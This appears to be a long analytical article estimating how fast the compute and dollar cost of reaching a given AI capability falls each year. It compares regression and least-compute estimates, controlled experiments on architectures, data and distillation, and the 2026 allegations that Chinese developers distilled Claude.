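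CAISI's cost comparison offers a partial check on whether V4 Pro reached its score at a far higher cost per answer than a comparable American model. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, which has a similar combined score, by adding up what each model cost to run on tasks that both solved. Depending on the benchmark, V4 Pro was between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive. These are customers' prices rather than the sellers' own costs, but they give no sign that V4 Pro's answers cost far more.

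## What past models show about the yearly fall in cost

V3 looks slightly cheap relative to the trend if g is 3, but expensive if g is 20. Published estimates of g vary even more. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites rates from 3 to 60 a year. If the reference model is one year older than the model being judged, the expected ratio is 20 times larger with a g of 60 than with a g of 3.

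Most of these estimates use the training compute, measured capability and release date of released models. One way to get g is to fit a formula that predicts capability from compute and date, then calculate how much less compute is needed to reach the same capability a year later. Another is to choose a score and plot over time the least compute any model had needed by then to reach it. The more steeply this line falls, the larger g is.

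### Fitting a formula to compute and date

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses over 200 evaluations of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from two standard collections. It fits a scaling law that allows methods to improve over time, and finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8 and is the source of the threefold figure for pretraining. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still quotes a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study, probably this one.

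The estimate is now mostly of historical interest. Its data end before the first reasoning models, and it excludes post-training. It assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, its lead author, concedes in his Epoch AI essay on software progress that this assumption is false, and cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the paper's.

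Ho also led the 2025 study behind Epoch AI's capability index. Once k is fixed in its formula, C = k × ln(F) + b, each model's capability C and training compute F give its b, the quality of its methods. Among the most capable models of their time, leaving out distilled ones, Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year. At a fixed capability, that rise replaces compute:

g = e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k) = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

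A rougher calculation shows where the 6 comes from. With k at 0.168, the effective compute of the best models grows about 26-fold a year. Their actual training compute grows about fivefold, so better methods must account for the remaining factor of about 5.

The result depends heavily on k. A smaller k means extra compute helps less, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a g of 4, while estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The line through all models gives a k of 0.22, which is probably too high, and g drops to 2.7.

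Ho and colleagues also used a standard regression to estimate the effects of compute and date together, which gave 20. The regression has trouble separating the two effects because later models have both more compute and better methods. The data can't show what a developer with 2023 methods would have achieved with 2025 amounts of compute.

In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used a different measure of capability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI lists their estimate of g as 3. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that they attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to compute. If training compute grew four- or fivefold a year over the period, that split implies a g of 3.3 to 3.9, which is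 reasonably close to Epoch AI's figure.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) has the largest dataset, with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression gives each major developer its own level of efficiency, which addresses part of Whitfill's objection. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods of the data. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so g is about 3.4.

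But that progress wasn't steady. The whole gain was already present in models from the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, and the regression shows no further shared improvement after that. A yearly average over such a short history can change a lot depending on the start and end dates.

### Tracing the least compute that reaches a score

Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest training run that reached a score of 15%, after correcting for guessing. At least one model had reached that score by January 2023. By the end of the data, the compute used in the smallest such run had fallen 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold among all developers. Over 26 months, g is therefore about 6 for major developers and about 60 for all developers.

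So the same models give a yearly fall by a factor of 3.4, 6 or 60, depending on how it is measured. The regression measures how much a typical developer improved, while the least-compute line follows the most efficient model at each date. The data include hundreds of small developers, so at least one is likely to have an extreme result. The smallest training run among the major developers was for Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is only enough compute to train a model with 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, which suggests that Nvidia built it from a larger model whose training isn't counted in the total.

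Ho and colleagues tried this approach on their own capability scale. They grouped models into narrow bands of capability and fitted a line in each band where at least three successive models had set a new low for compute. The yearly fall in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold across these bands, with a median of about 10-fold. They considered these results less reliable than their main estimate and put them in an appendix.

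Scher made the approach his main method in December 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For every fifth point on the index, he found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them.

Scher had usable lines for twelve scores, and the median fall was 16-fold a year. He also averaged the slopes of nine lines, giving less weight to scores with poor data, and got 57-fold, which he rounded to 60 in his title. Six of the nine slopes were between 8.6 and 26. The highest, for models scoring at least 45, was an implausible 30,000 or so. That line covers less than seven months, and the fitted compute fell a little over 300-fold in that time, which becomes about 30,000-fold when converted to a yearly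 rate. The median is the better summary of his data because it stays at 16 without that one line, while the weighted average drops from 57 to 25.

### Two Qwen models

To check the trend, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, plus 10% for post-training, this took

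1.1 × 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

He estimated that training the newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, 11 times less than the older model. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, though it trained on roughly twice as much text. It also scored higher.

If we treat the two models as equally capable, g is 11 raised to the power 12 ÷ 7.5, or about 46. The newer model was better, so the true figure for this pair is higher. The actual ratio is 11, while the expected ratio after seven and a half months is 2.4 if g is 4, 4.2 if g is 10 and 6.5 if g is 20. Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore beat the trend at all three rates, and would be on trend only if g were close to Scher's 57.

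The newer model, unlike the older one, reasons at length before answering, which helps its scores. But Scher found that the two base models, before post-training, were also very close in capability, so the reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Most of the saving came from using far fewer parameters per token. Alibaba would have to find another change of that size within eight months to keep up the pace.

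Scher also picked a favorable pair, since both models used close to the least compute for their capability when they came out. The comparison therefore describes the most efficient models available. It shows that a developer can cut training compute 11-fold in under eight months, which makes a g of 3 hard to defend as a limit on what followers can do. But one such pair doesn't establish what a typical competent follower should achieve.

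### Objections to the high estimates

The median was still 16 when Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which a commenter on his post had blamed for the high result. The steep line at a score of 45 also still falls more than 3,000-fold a year without Grok 3. Other lines are more sensitive to which models are included. The line for a score of 10 is based on three models, and removing one of them can cut its yearly fall from 70-fold to 1.15-fold.

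Errors in the compute data are a more general problem because they don't cancel out. The method uses the lowest compute at each score, so it tends to select models with underestimated compute. Scher found that early versions of his analysis gave rates around 200 because Epoch AI's database had wrong entries for a couple of models. He corrected those entries, but smaller errors of the same kind probably remain.

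The commenter also objected that developers are more likely to have trained later models with the tests in mind, and Scher accepted this as an important limitation. Ho and colleagues found a small advantage on tests that leading developers report, equivalent to a factor of 2 in compute. If later models had gained all of that advantage in a single year, removing it would lower Scher's median from 16 to 8. His index also includes newer kinds of tasks, such as using software tools, that few developers trained for in 2023, which makes the early models look worse than they did at the time.

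The same commenter argued that reasoning models shift part of the cost from training to use, so training compute no longer measures what a capability costs. Scher replied that reasoning is an improvement in method like any other, and that the cost of use is usually small. He cited a study in which a working software exploit cost about $24. The commenter thought such costs do matter for the most valuable tasks models can now do.

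Both have a point, but the switch to reasoning happened only once, which matters for g because g is a yearly rate. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency on two science and mathematics benchmarks. Over the roughly two years of Scher's data, that is a factor of about 3 a year, and without it his median of 16 would be about 5. This correction is crude because his index includes other kinds of tests, where reasoning may have helped less. But in 2026 the reference model and the new model usually both reason, and in those cases a g that includes the switch is too high.

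Missing data could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers of closed models seldom publish how much compute they used, so many of the best models don't appear on Scher's lines. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and including it would make that line less steep. The commenter expected the missing models, on the whole, to make the estimate too low.

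After these exchanges, the two held similar views. The commenter said the cost of reaching a benchmark score could reasonably fall at rates of 16 to 26, though these were perhaps slightly high, and agreed that 3 was too low for followers.

### What became of the 2026 forecasts

Both of them also forecast how little training compute any model would need to score 65 on the index by September 29, 2026. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

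| Forecaster | Least compute | 80% range | Implied g | Range for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 | 2–200 |
| Commenter | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13 | 4–63 |

The date has passed, but the forecasts can't be settled as written because Artificial Analysis changed the index. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported that the best models scored 50 on version 4.0, down from 73 on the previous version. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a 52. By June, after another revision to the index, the same model scored 44. In early August, the highest score Artificial Analysis reported for any model was 63. Taken literally, no model had reached 65 at any cost, though many were clearly better than V3.2-Exp.

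A proportional conversion puts the old score of 65 at about 45 on version 4.0 and about 38 on the version used that summer. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, with only 27 billion parameters, scored 52, which is far above that level. But small models can take a lot of compute to train. If Qwen 3.8 27B uses all its parameters for every token, a budget of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would cover less than 2 trillion tokens, about a tenth of what Qwen2.5 trained on. Qwen 3.8 27B almost certainly used more compute than either central forecast. A weaker model trained with less compute could still have met one of those forecasts, because it only had to match V3.2-Exp.

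Settling the question would take scores on the old set of ten tests for small 2026 models with known compute. Even then, counting only pretraining could give the wrong answer. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that further training of the existing V4 Flash model raised its score from 40 to 50 between April and the end of July. A record of pretraining compute would show a ten-point gain for nothing. (The index has since moved to version 5.0, on which, as Raschka shows, Mistral's new Large 4 scores only 26.)

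### Which rate a follower should meet

Scher's lines measure catch-up progress, which concerns capabilities that some model already has. Frontier progress is the capability that better methods add to the most advanced models at a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well older methods would have worked with today's compute, and nobody trains huge models with outdated methods.

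Ho and colleagues' main estimate more closely reflects frontier progress because it tracks the most capable models and excludes distilled ones. It implies that better methods alone would raise the best models' capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the total rise.

Mertens and colleagues give methods a much smaller role at the frontier. In their data, extra compute is enough to explain the entire improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. But they rely on an outside estimate, which they admit is very uncertain, that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This is eight times the largest run in Epoch AI's list and probably far too high, which would exaggerate the role of compute. They got similar results without these outside estimates, so compute probably matters more than methods at the frontier, but how much more is uncertain.

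Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers can copy the leader's methods and train on its outputs. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho guesses that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, though he calls the evidence patchy. Progress at the frontier could in principle be just as fast, if extra compute helps so little there that better methods become more valuable.

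A cheap model that matches an older one should be held to the catch-up rate. The trend calculation is meant to show whether another competent developer could have trained an equally good model for the same cost at the time, and that developer could have read the same papers and copied the same models. Using the slower frontier rate would give the cheap model's developer credit for shortcuts that were open to everyone. The frontier rate is appropriate when a cheap model is better than all earlier models, because its developer had nobody to catch up with.

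The right rate also depends on the reference model. The commenter suggested using one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a wastefully trained model is easier to match for less money. A model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably efficient for its time, which is a good reason not to use the highest catch-up rates when it is the reference.

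In February 2026, Ho's best guess for g, counting both pretraining and post-training, was 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. After weighing his results against earlier work, Scher judged g to be 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. The table lists these figures alongside the measured estimates.

| Source | Approach | g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Formula, pretraining only | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 (95%) |
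| Ho and colleagues | Formula, main estimate | 6 | 1–50 (across Llama families) |
| Ho and colleagues | Formula, compute and date together | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Least compute | 10 | 2–400 (across bands) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Formula, time horizons | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Formula, shared progress | 3.4 | – |
| Mertens and colleagues | Least compute | 6 or 60 | major developers or all |
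| Scher | Least compute | 16 or 57 | median or weighted average |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | Judgment | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Scher | Judgment | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |

These estimates are not fully independent, because Ho led two of the studies and made one of the judgments, and Scher used Epoch AI's compute data. Ho's essay also includes a comparison that gives a lower g, of 2 to 5. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did much better on a broad knowledge test. This comparison covers a longer period than Scher's data, so progress may have sped up, or the switch to reasoning may have raised the recent figures a lot.

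For a follower, 10 is a sensible starting value for g, and repeating the calculation with 3 and 20 shows whether the result depends on that choice. The result for V3 does. If s is 0.47, as the index scores for the June version of Sonnet suggest, the expected ratio is 1.8 to 3.2 when g is 10 and 2.7 to 5.7 when g is 20. Sonnet actually cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much as V3, so V3 was cheaper than the trend if g is 10, but on trend if g is 20 and Sonnet cost $20 million to $30 million.

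### How far single models stray from the trend

Even with the right g, we shouldn't expect every model to lie exactly on the trend. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Models from the same developer also varied widely. After allowing for date and compute, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

If those differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one model in six uses its compute at least four times as efficiently as its developer's average. Some of that spread must come from errors in the compute figures or luck on one test. Even so, a developer with no special method could easily produce a model that beats the trend by a factor of 2 or 3.

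The regression also provides little evidence that DeepSeek is unusually efficient in general. It estimates that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and its coefficient for Meta implies about 4.8 times, though the margins of error overlap. These figures are averages over each company's models, many of them small, so they don't contradict the comparison in which V3 needed far less compute than Llama 3.1 405B.

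### From compute to dollars

Every value of g in the table is a fall in compute. The fall in dollars is usually larger, because each dollar buys more computing as chips improve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) already pointed out that the two gains multiply:

yearly fall in dollars = yearly fall in compute × yearly gain in computing per dollar

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the hardware gain at about 1.5 times a year over six decades, and Epoch AI's growth rates for frontier training imply about 1.4. Multiplying by a hardware gain of 1.4 turns a g of 10 in compute into 14 in dollars. Amodei's estimate of 4 seems to include hardware. If so, it is about 2.8 in compute, which is closer to the older pretraining estimate than to Ho's 10.

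*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that training a small model called nanochat cost $73, whereas GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with similar performance, cost about $43,000. That is a 600-fold fall over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for about a factor of 6, which leaves a factor of 100, or 1.9-fold a year, for better methods. Someone who used the fall in dollar cost to measure progress in methods would overestimate the total gain sixfold.

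The right rate therefore depends on the units in which the developer reported its training. If both models' totals are in FLOP, the right rate for compute is g. The same g works for GPU-hours if both developers used similar chips and kept them about equally busy. For dollar costs, the rate should also include the hardware gain, unless both developers used the same kind of chip at the same price. Export controls can keep a Chinese developer from buying the newest chips, and the price of a given chip may rise in a shortage, as Anthropic's costly short-term contracts in 2026 suggest. In either case, the usual hardware gain is too high.

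### What customers' prices can show

Prices are easier to observe than training costs. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It estimated that better algorithms alone lowered the price about 3-fold a year. According to Tadepalli, that estimate has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 and rests on a small set of models from a short period.

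The price of a whole benchmark run is a better measure than the price per token, because newer models often produce many more tokens. Scher's quick analysis found that prices per token fell by a median of about 37-fold a year, but that measure can be misleading. The newer of his two Qwen models took one-eleventh of the older one's training compute, yet it cost about 11 times as much to run through the index (about $38, compared with about $3.40). It produced some 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million, and each token cost slightly more.

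Even accurate running costs don't show how much training costs have fallen. A model with a third as many active parameters costs about a third as much to run. Training it on the same amount of text also takes a third of the compute. If the developer follows the Chinchilla rule and cuts the text in proportion, training takes a ninth of the compute. If it triples the text to make up for the smaller size, training takes as much compute as before. A threefold yearly fall in running costs is therefore compatible with almost any g between 1 and 9.

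In October 2026, Tadepalli combined the figure from *The Price of Progress* with three estimates based on training and got a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This is the newest pooled estimate, but it is a poor choice of g for judging a cheap model's training cost. Tadepalli was estimating how fast AI becomes cheaper to run, and one of the three training estimates deliberately leaves out gains that grow with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports the experiments behind that estimate, found that such gains make up most of the total.

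## What controlled experiments show about the source of the savings

A new model that matches an old one with a tenth of the compute usually differs from it in design, training data and size. Data on released models can show that developers needed less compute, but not which of these changes saved it. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing, train the model again and compare how much compute the two versions need for the same result. The source of the savings matters when judging a cheap model, because some savings appear only in large training runs and others depend on a stronger model that another company paid to train.

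### An old design against a new one

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and modern Transformers at many sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and about 29 million for the Transformers. An LSTM is an older kind of language model that reads text one token at a time. They trained both kinds on the same web text, tuned the training settings separately for each, and measured loss, a model's error in predicting the next token.

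To match the loss of a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. (Epoch AI's figure of 6.3 comes from the paper's first version.) The saving grows because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. For both designs, the results fit the formula

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, 1.9 is the error that no model could remove, and A is a constant for each design. The exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The saving therefore grows as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4, so 7.9 at 10^15 FLOP becomes about 30 at 3 × 10^16.

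Frontier models use far more compute than this, so the researchers extended the lines. The first version of the paper extended them to 10^23 FLOP, where the total gain exceeded 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. The revised version stops at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the researchers treat as the budget of a large training run in 2023. At that scale, the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

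Both totals are extrapolations far beyond the tested range. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the revised version extends their line more than 100,000-fold and the first version extends it a million-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the 3,360-fold total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The yearly rate is less sensitive, because over 11 years the low and high ends of that range equal 1.8-fold and 2.6-fold a year.

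Most of the 3,360-fold saving comes from two changes. Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and balancing parameters and training text by the Chinchilla rule accounts for another factor of 3.7. All the other improvements together contribute a factor of only 2.6.

The smaller improvements also overlap. The researchers put four older components back into a modern Transformer, one at a time. Multiplying the four losses in efficiency suggested that the modern components together made training 3.55 times as efficient. But when they put back all four at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33. Their explanation is that parts of a system suit one another, so a single old part does more harm in a modern model than in the model it came from.

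Amodei's account of many small gains that multiply is therefore too simple, at least for these components. If a developer's technical report lists five improvements of 1.3-fold each, they multiply to 3.7-fold, but the real saving could be much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do.

### When scaling curves are not parallel

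If a new method saves more in larger training runs, no single g is right for every model. The table shows this with invented scores. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with last year's methods and 12.5 with this year's.

| Score | Compute with last year's methods | Compute with this year's methods | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.0 |
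| 60 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.3 |

Suppose a new model reaches 40 points with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The trend predicts 4 × 10^23 FLOP for that score, so the model did slightly better than expected. Someone who had measured g on frontier models would use g = 6.3, expect 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and conclude that the model had used almost twice the expected compute.

The capability factor s also depends on which year's curve we use. Suppose we compare a new 50-point model with last year's 60-point model. The expected ratio from the table is 10^26 ÷ (2.5 × 10^24), or 40. We get the same ratio if we apply the g for 60 points (6.3) and then move down this year's curve, where s is also 6.3, or if we move down last year's curve, where s is 10, and then apply the g for 50 points (4). But multiplying the g of 6.3 by the s of 10 gives 63, which overstates the new model's cost relative to the trend by more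 than half.

These invented curves probably diverge much faster than the curves of recent models. Gundlach and colleagues also tested a Transformer with components from around 2017, and its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern 0.093. With a difference this small, a tenfold increase in compute raises the saving by only about 11%. The large change in slope came from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer, and a cheap model and a reference model from the year before are both almost certainly Transformers.

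The 2.1-fold yearly rate also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, which use all their parameters on every token. Applying a rate measured against LSTMs to two Transformers therefore counts the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which both developers had already made.

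Recent curves are nearly parallel, but mixture of experts may be an exception. Gundlach and colleagues took their factor of 2 for it from earlier studies and treated it as constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers with larger estimates, one of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. Their estimates differ, but both papers find that the saving grows with compute.

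If even the lower of those estimates is right, mixture of experts alone could explain most of V3's 11-fold advantage over Llama 3.1 405B in GPU-hours. Researchers had published work on the method years before Meta trained Llama without it, which is another reason to consider Llama a poor reference.

### Progress at one small size

In a follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach estimated progress with both size and data held fixed. The evidence comes from a public contest to train a small model, with about 124 million active parameters, to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Every record includes its code and training time. Gundlach used the contest as a stand-in for progress since GPT-2 in 2019 and found that the compute needed had fallen about 30-fold by 2026, or 1.6-fold a year.

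The earlier paper's lines give almost the same rate, 1.58-fold a year, for models held at 10^18 FLOP, compared with 2.1-fold at the frontier, where training compute was growing. The gap between these rates compounds to about 17-fold over a decade, but over one year it changes the expected ratio by only about a third. For a reference model a year old, using a g of 20 instead of 3 changes the expected ratio far more than scale does.

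Contestants can use tricks that work only at one size, and the contest's founder has said that some of their innovations probably won't work in larger models. The contest also can't show whether a method would save more at the frontier. Gundlach estimates that contestants gained only about 1.1-fold from running the same arithmetic faster, which suggests that a g measured in FLOP can also serve for GPU-hours. But their starting code was already well optimized, so a developer with poorly optimized code could gain more from this.

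### How much better data saves

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) varied the training text, which neither of these experiments did. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. The earliest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The latest was OLMo-2's recipe and UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a program to pick out the text that helps models most. Patel and Han trained every combination of recipe and text at one compute budget and tested some of them at other budgets, up to 10^19 FLOP.

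Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both improved efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The separate savings would multiply to 44-fold if they didn't overlap, so here too the gains overlap.

The size of the data saving depends on the tests. Training on the Pile, a collection from the middle of the period that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because their tests use ordinary English prose, which much of the Pile doesn't resemble. So some data may look better only because it is closer to the test questions.

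Beren Millidge also argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have moved their training data toward the tasks that people care about and measure. Llama 2 is probably still better than the much newer Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam, but people rarely want a model for those topics. The shift in data saves compute on useful tasks, but an experiment that measures loss on general web text will miss much of that saving.

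Gundlach estimates a smaller saving from data, 2- to 4-fold between the original GPT-2 and its recent replications when the amount of text is the same. The replications saved about 10-fold at the smallest size, but part of that came from using fresh text instead of repeating the same text many times. Including the full saving raises the estimate of progress since 2019 from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold a year. That figure also depends on a single test, in which the model chooses how a passage continues.

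Better data may also help large models less than small ones. Patel and Han suggest that poor text takes up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model has room to learn almost anything useful. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the text at all. If so, improvements in data make g higher for small models than for large ones, the opposite of the effect of switching to Transformers.

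For the trend calculation, savings from public text collections are part of the ordinary fall in cost, because any follower can download the collections. Savings from purchased data are different, because the data may reduce the GPU-hours a developer needs, but its price doesn't appear in the cost of the training run. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell training data, at around $1 billion each.

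The experiments give yearly rates of 1.6 to 2.2, well below the g of 10 suggested for a follower. These rates aren't a good replacement for that figure, because the experiments cover pretraining with published methods and leave out reinforcement learning and distillation. Distillation may be the largest saving available to a company that is catching up. The experiments do show that a follower can't expect a tenfold yearly saving from better network designs alone.

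### What distillation saves

DeepSeek tested distillation by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The table gives the scores Epoch AI reports on two mathematics tests, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The compute figures are rough. They assume that Alibaba trained every size of model on 18 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen2.5-72B, and R1's figure is for the pretraining of V3.

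| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining compute | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

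The 7-billion-parameter model used less than a quarter of V3's pretraining compute. It came within five points of R1 on MATH but scored almost a third lower than R1 on GPQA. The smallest model kept nearly all of R1's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests, so judging by MATH alone would overstate how much distillation preserved.

The 800,000 distillation examples contain about 4 billion tokens, and training the 32-billion-parameter model on them for one pass takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly $1,200 at V3's cost per operation. A headline could truthfully give that as the cost of building a strong reasoning model, but it would leave out pretraining, which took slightly more compute than V3's. Distillation avoided most of the cost of training the model to reason, but the complete model was no cheaper than its teacher.

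The saving from distillation is how much more pretraining the student would have needed to score as well without its teacher. Epoch AI estimates that it would have needed several times as much for GPQA and at least a hundred times as much for MATH. Epoch AI also estimates a several-fold saving for broad capability, but the evidence is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

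Anson Ho, who wrote that analysis, would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities. He also doubts that distillation alone can produce a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, because a model usually needs to learn from its own trial and error. Distillation could therefore plausibly explain why a newcomer's model cost a few times less than expected, but it is a poor explanation for a hundredfold gap unless the claim is about one narrow test.

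### The allegations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said this broke its terms of service and regional access restrictions. Its complaint is about permission, since it also called distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models.

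In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, according to a letter seen by Reuters. Chen and Zhang (2026) responded in the Chinese state-run Global Times with *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and said distillation was common across the industry. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper before publication.

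Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported in July that US official Michael Kratsios had also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Researchers soon objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. By October, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted that the disclosures did not quantify how large a role distillation plays in Chinese AI.

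Anthropic competes with these companies, and the amount of training they saved can't be inferred from the number of exchanges. Epoch AI roughly estimates that MiniMax obtained 100 billion tokens, based on 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1 into Qwen, so it would be enough to make a real difference to post-training. But the length of an exchange is a guess, and nobody outside MiniMax knows how much of the text it trained on. The allegations are a reason to consider distillation as an explanation for a low cost, but they don't justify adjusting any model's cost by a specific amount.

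### Whether to count the teacher's cost

Developers and researchers normally count only the student's training, not the compute that trained the teacher. Epoch AI notes that this makes distillation look like a large gain in efficiency. Arguably, part of the teacher's compute belongs in the student's cost, because distillation can't reach capabilities beyond those that somebody has already paid to develop.

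The opposing argument is that the teacher's developer trained it for its own customers and would have spent the money anyway, so the student's developer adds only the fees for using the teacher. There is also no sensible way to divide the teacher's cost among its students. If a $100 million teacher had ten students, each would owe $10 million, but if it had only two, each would owe $50 million. A student's training would then seem less efficient just because fewer other companies had copied the same teacher.

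Which argument is right depends on the question. Suppose a newcomer matches that $100 million model a year later for $5 million, and that distillation cut the compute it needed to a quarter. The $5 million plus any fees is the right figure for judging how easily the capability can spread, because the next company could also learn from the teacher. A government worried about who could build such a model would want that figure.

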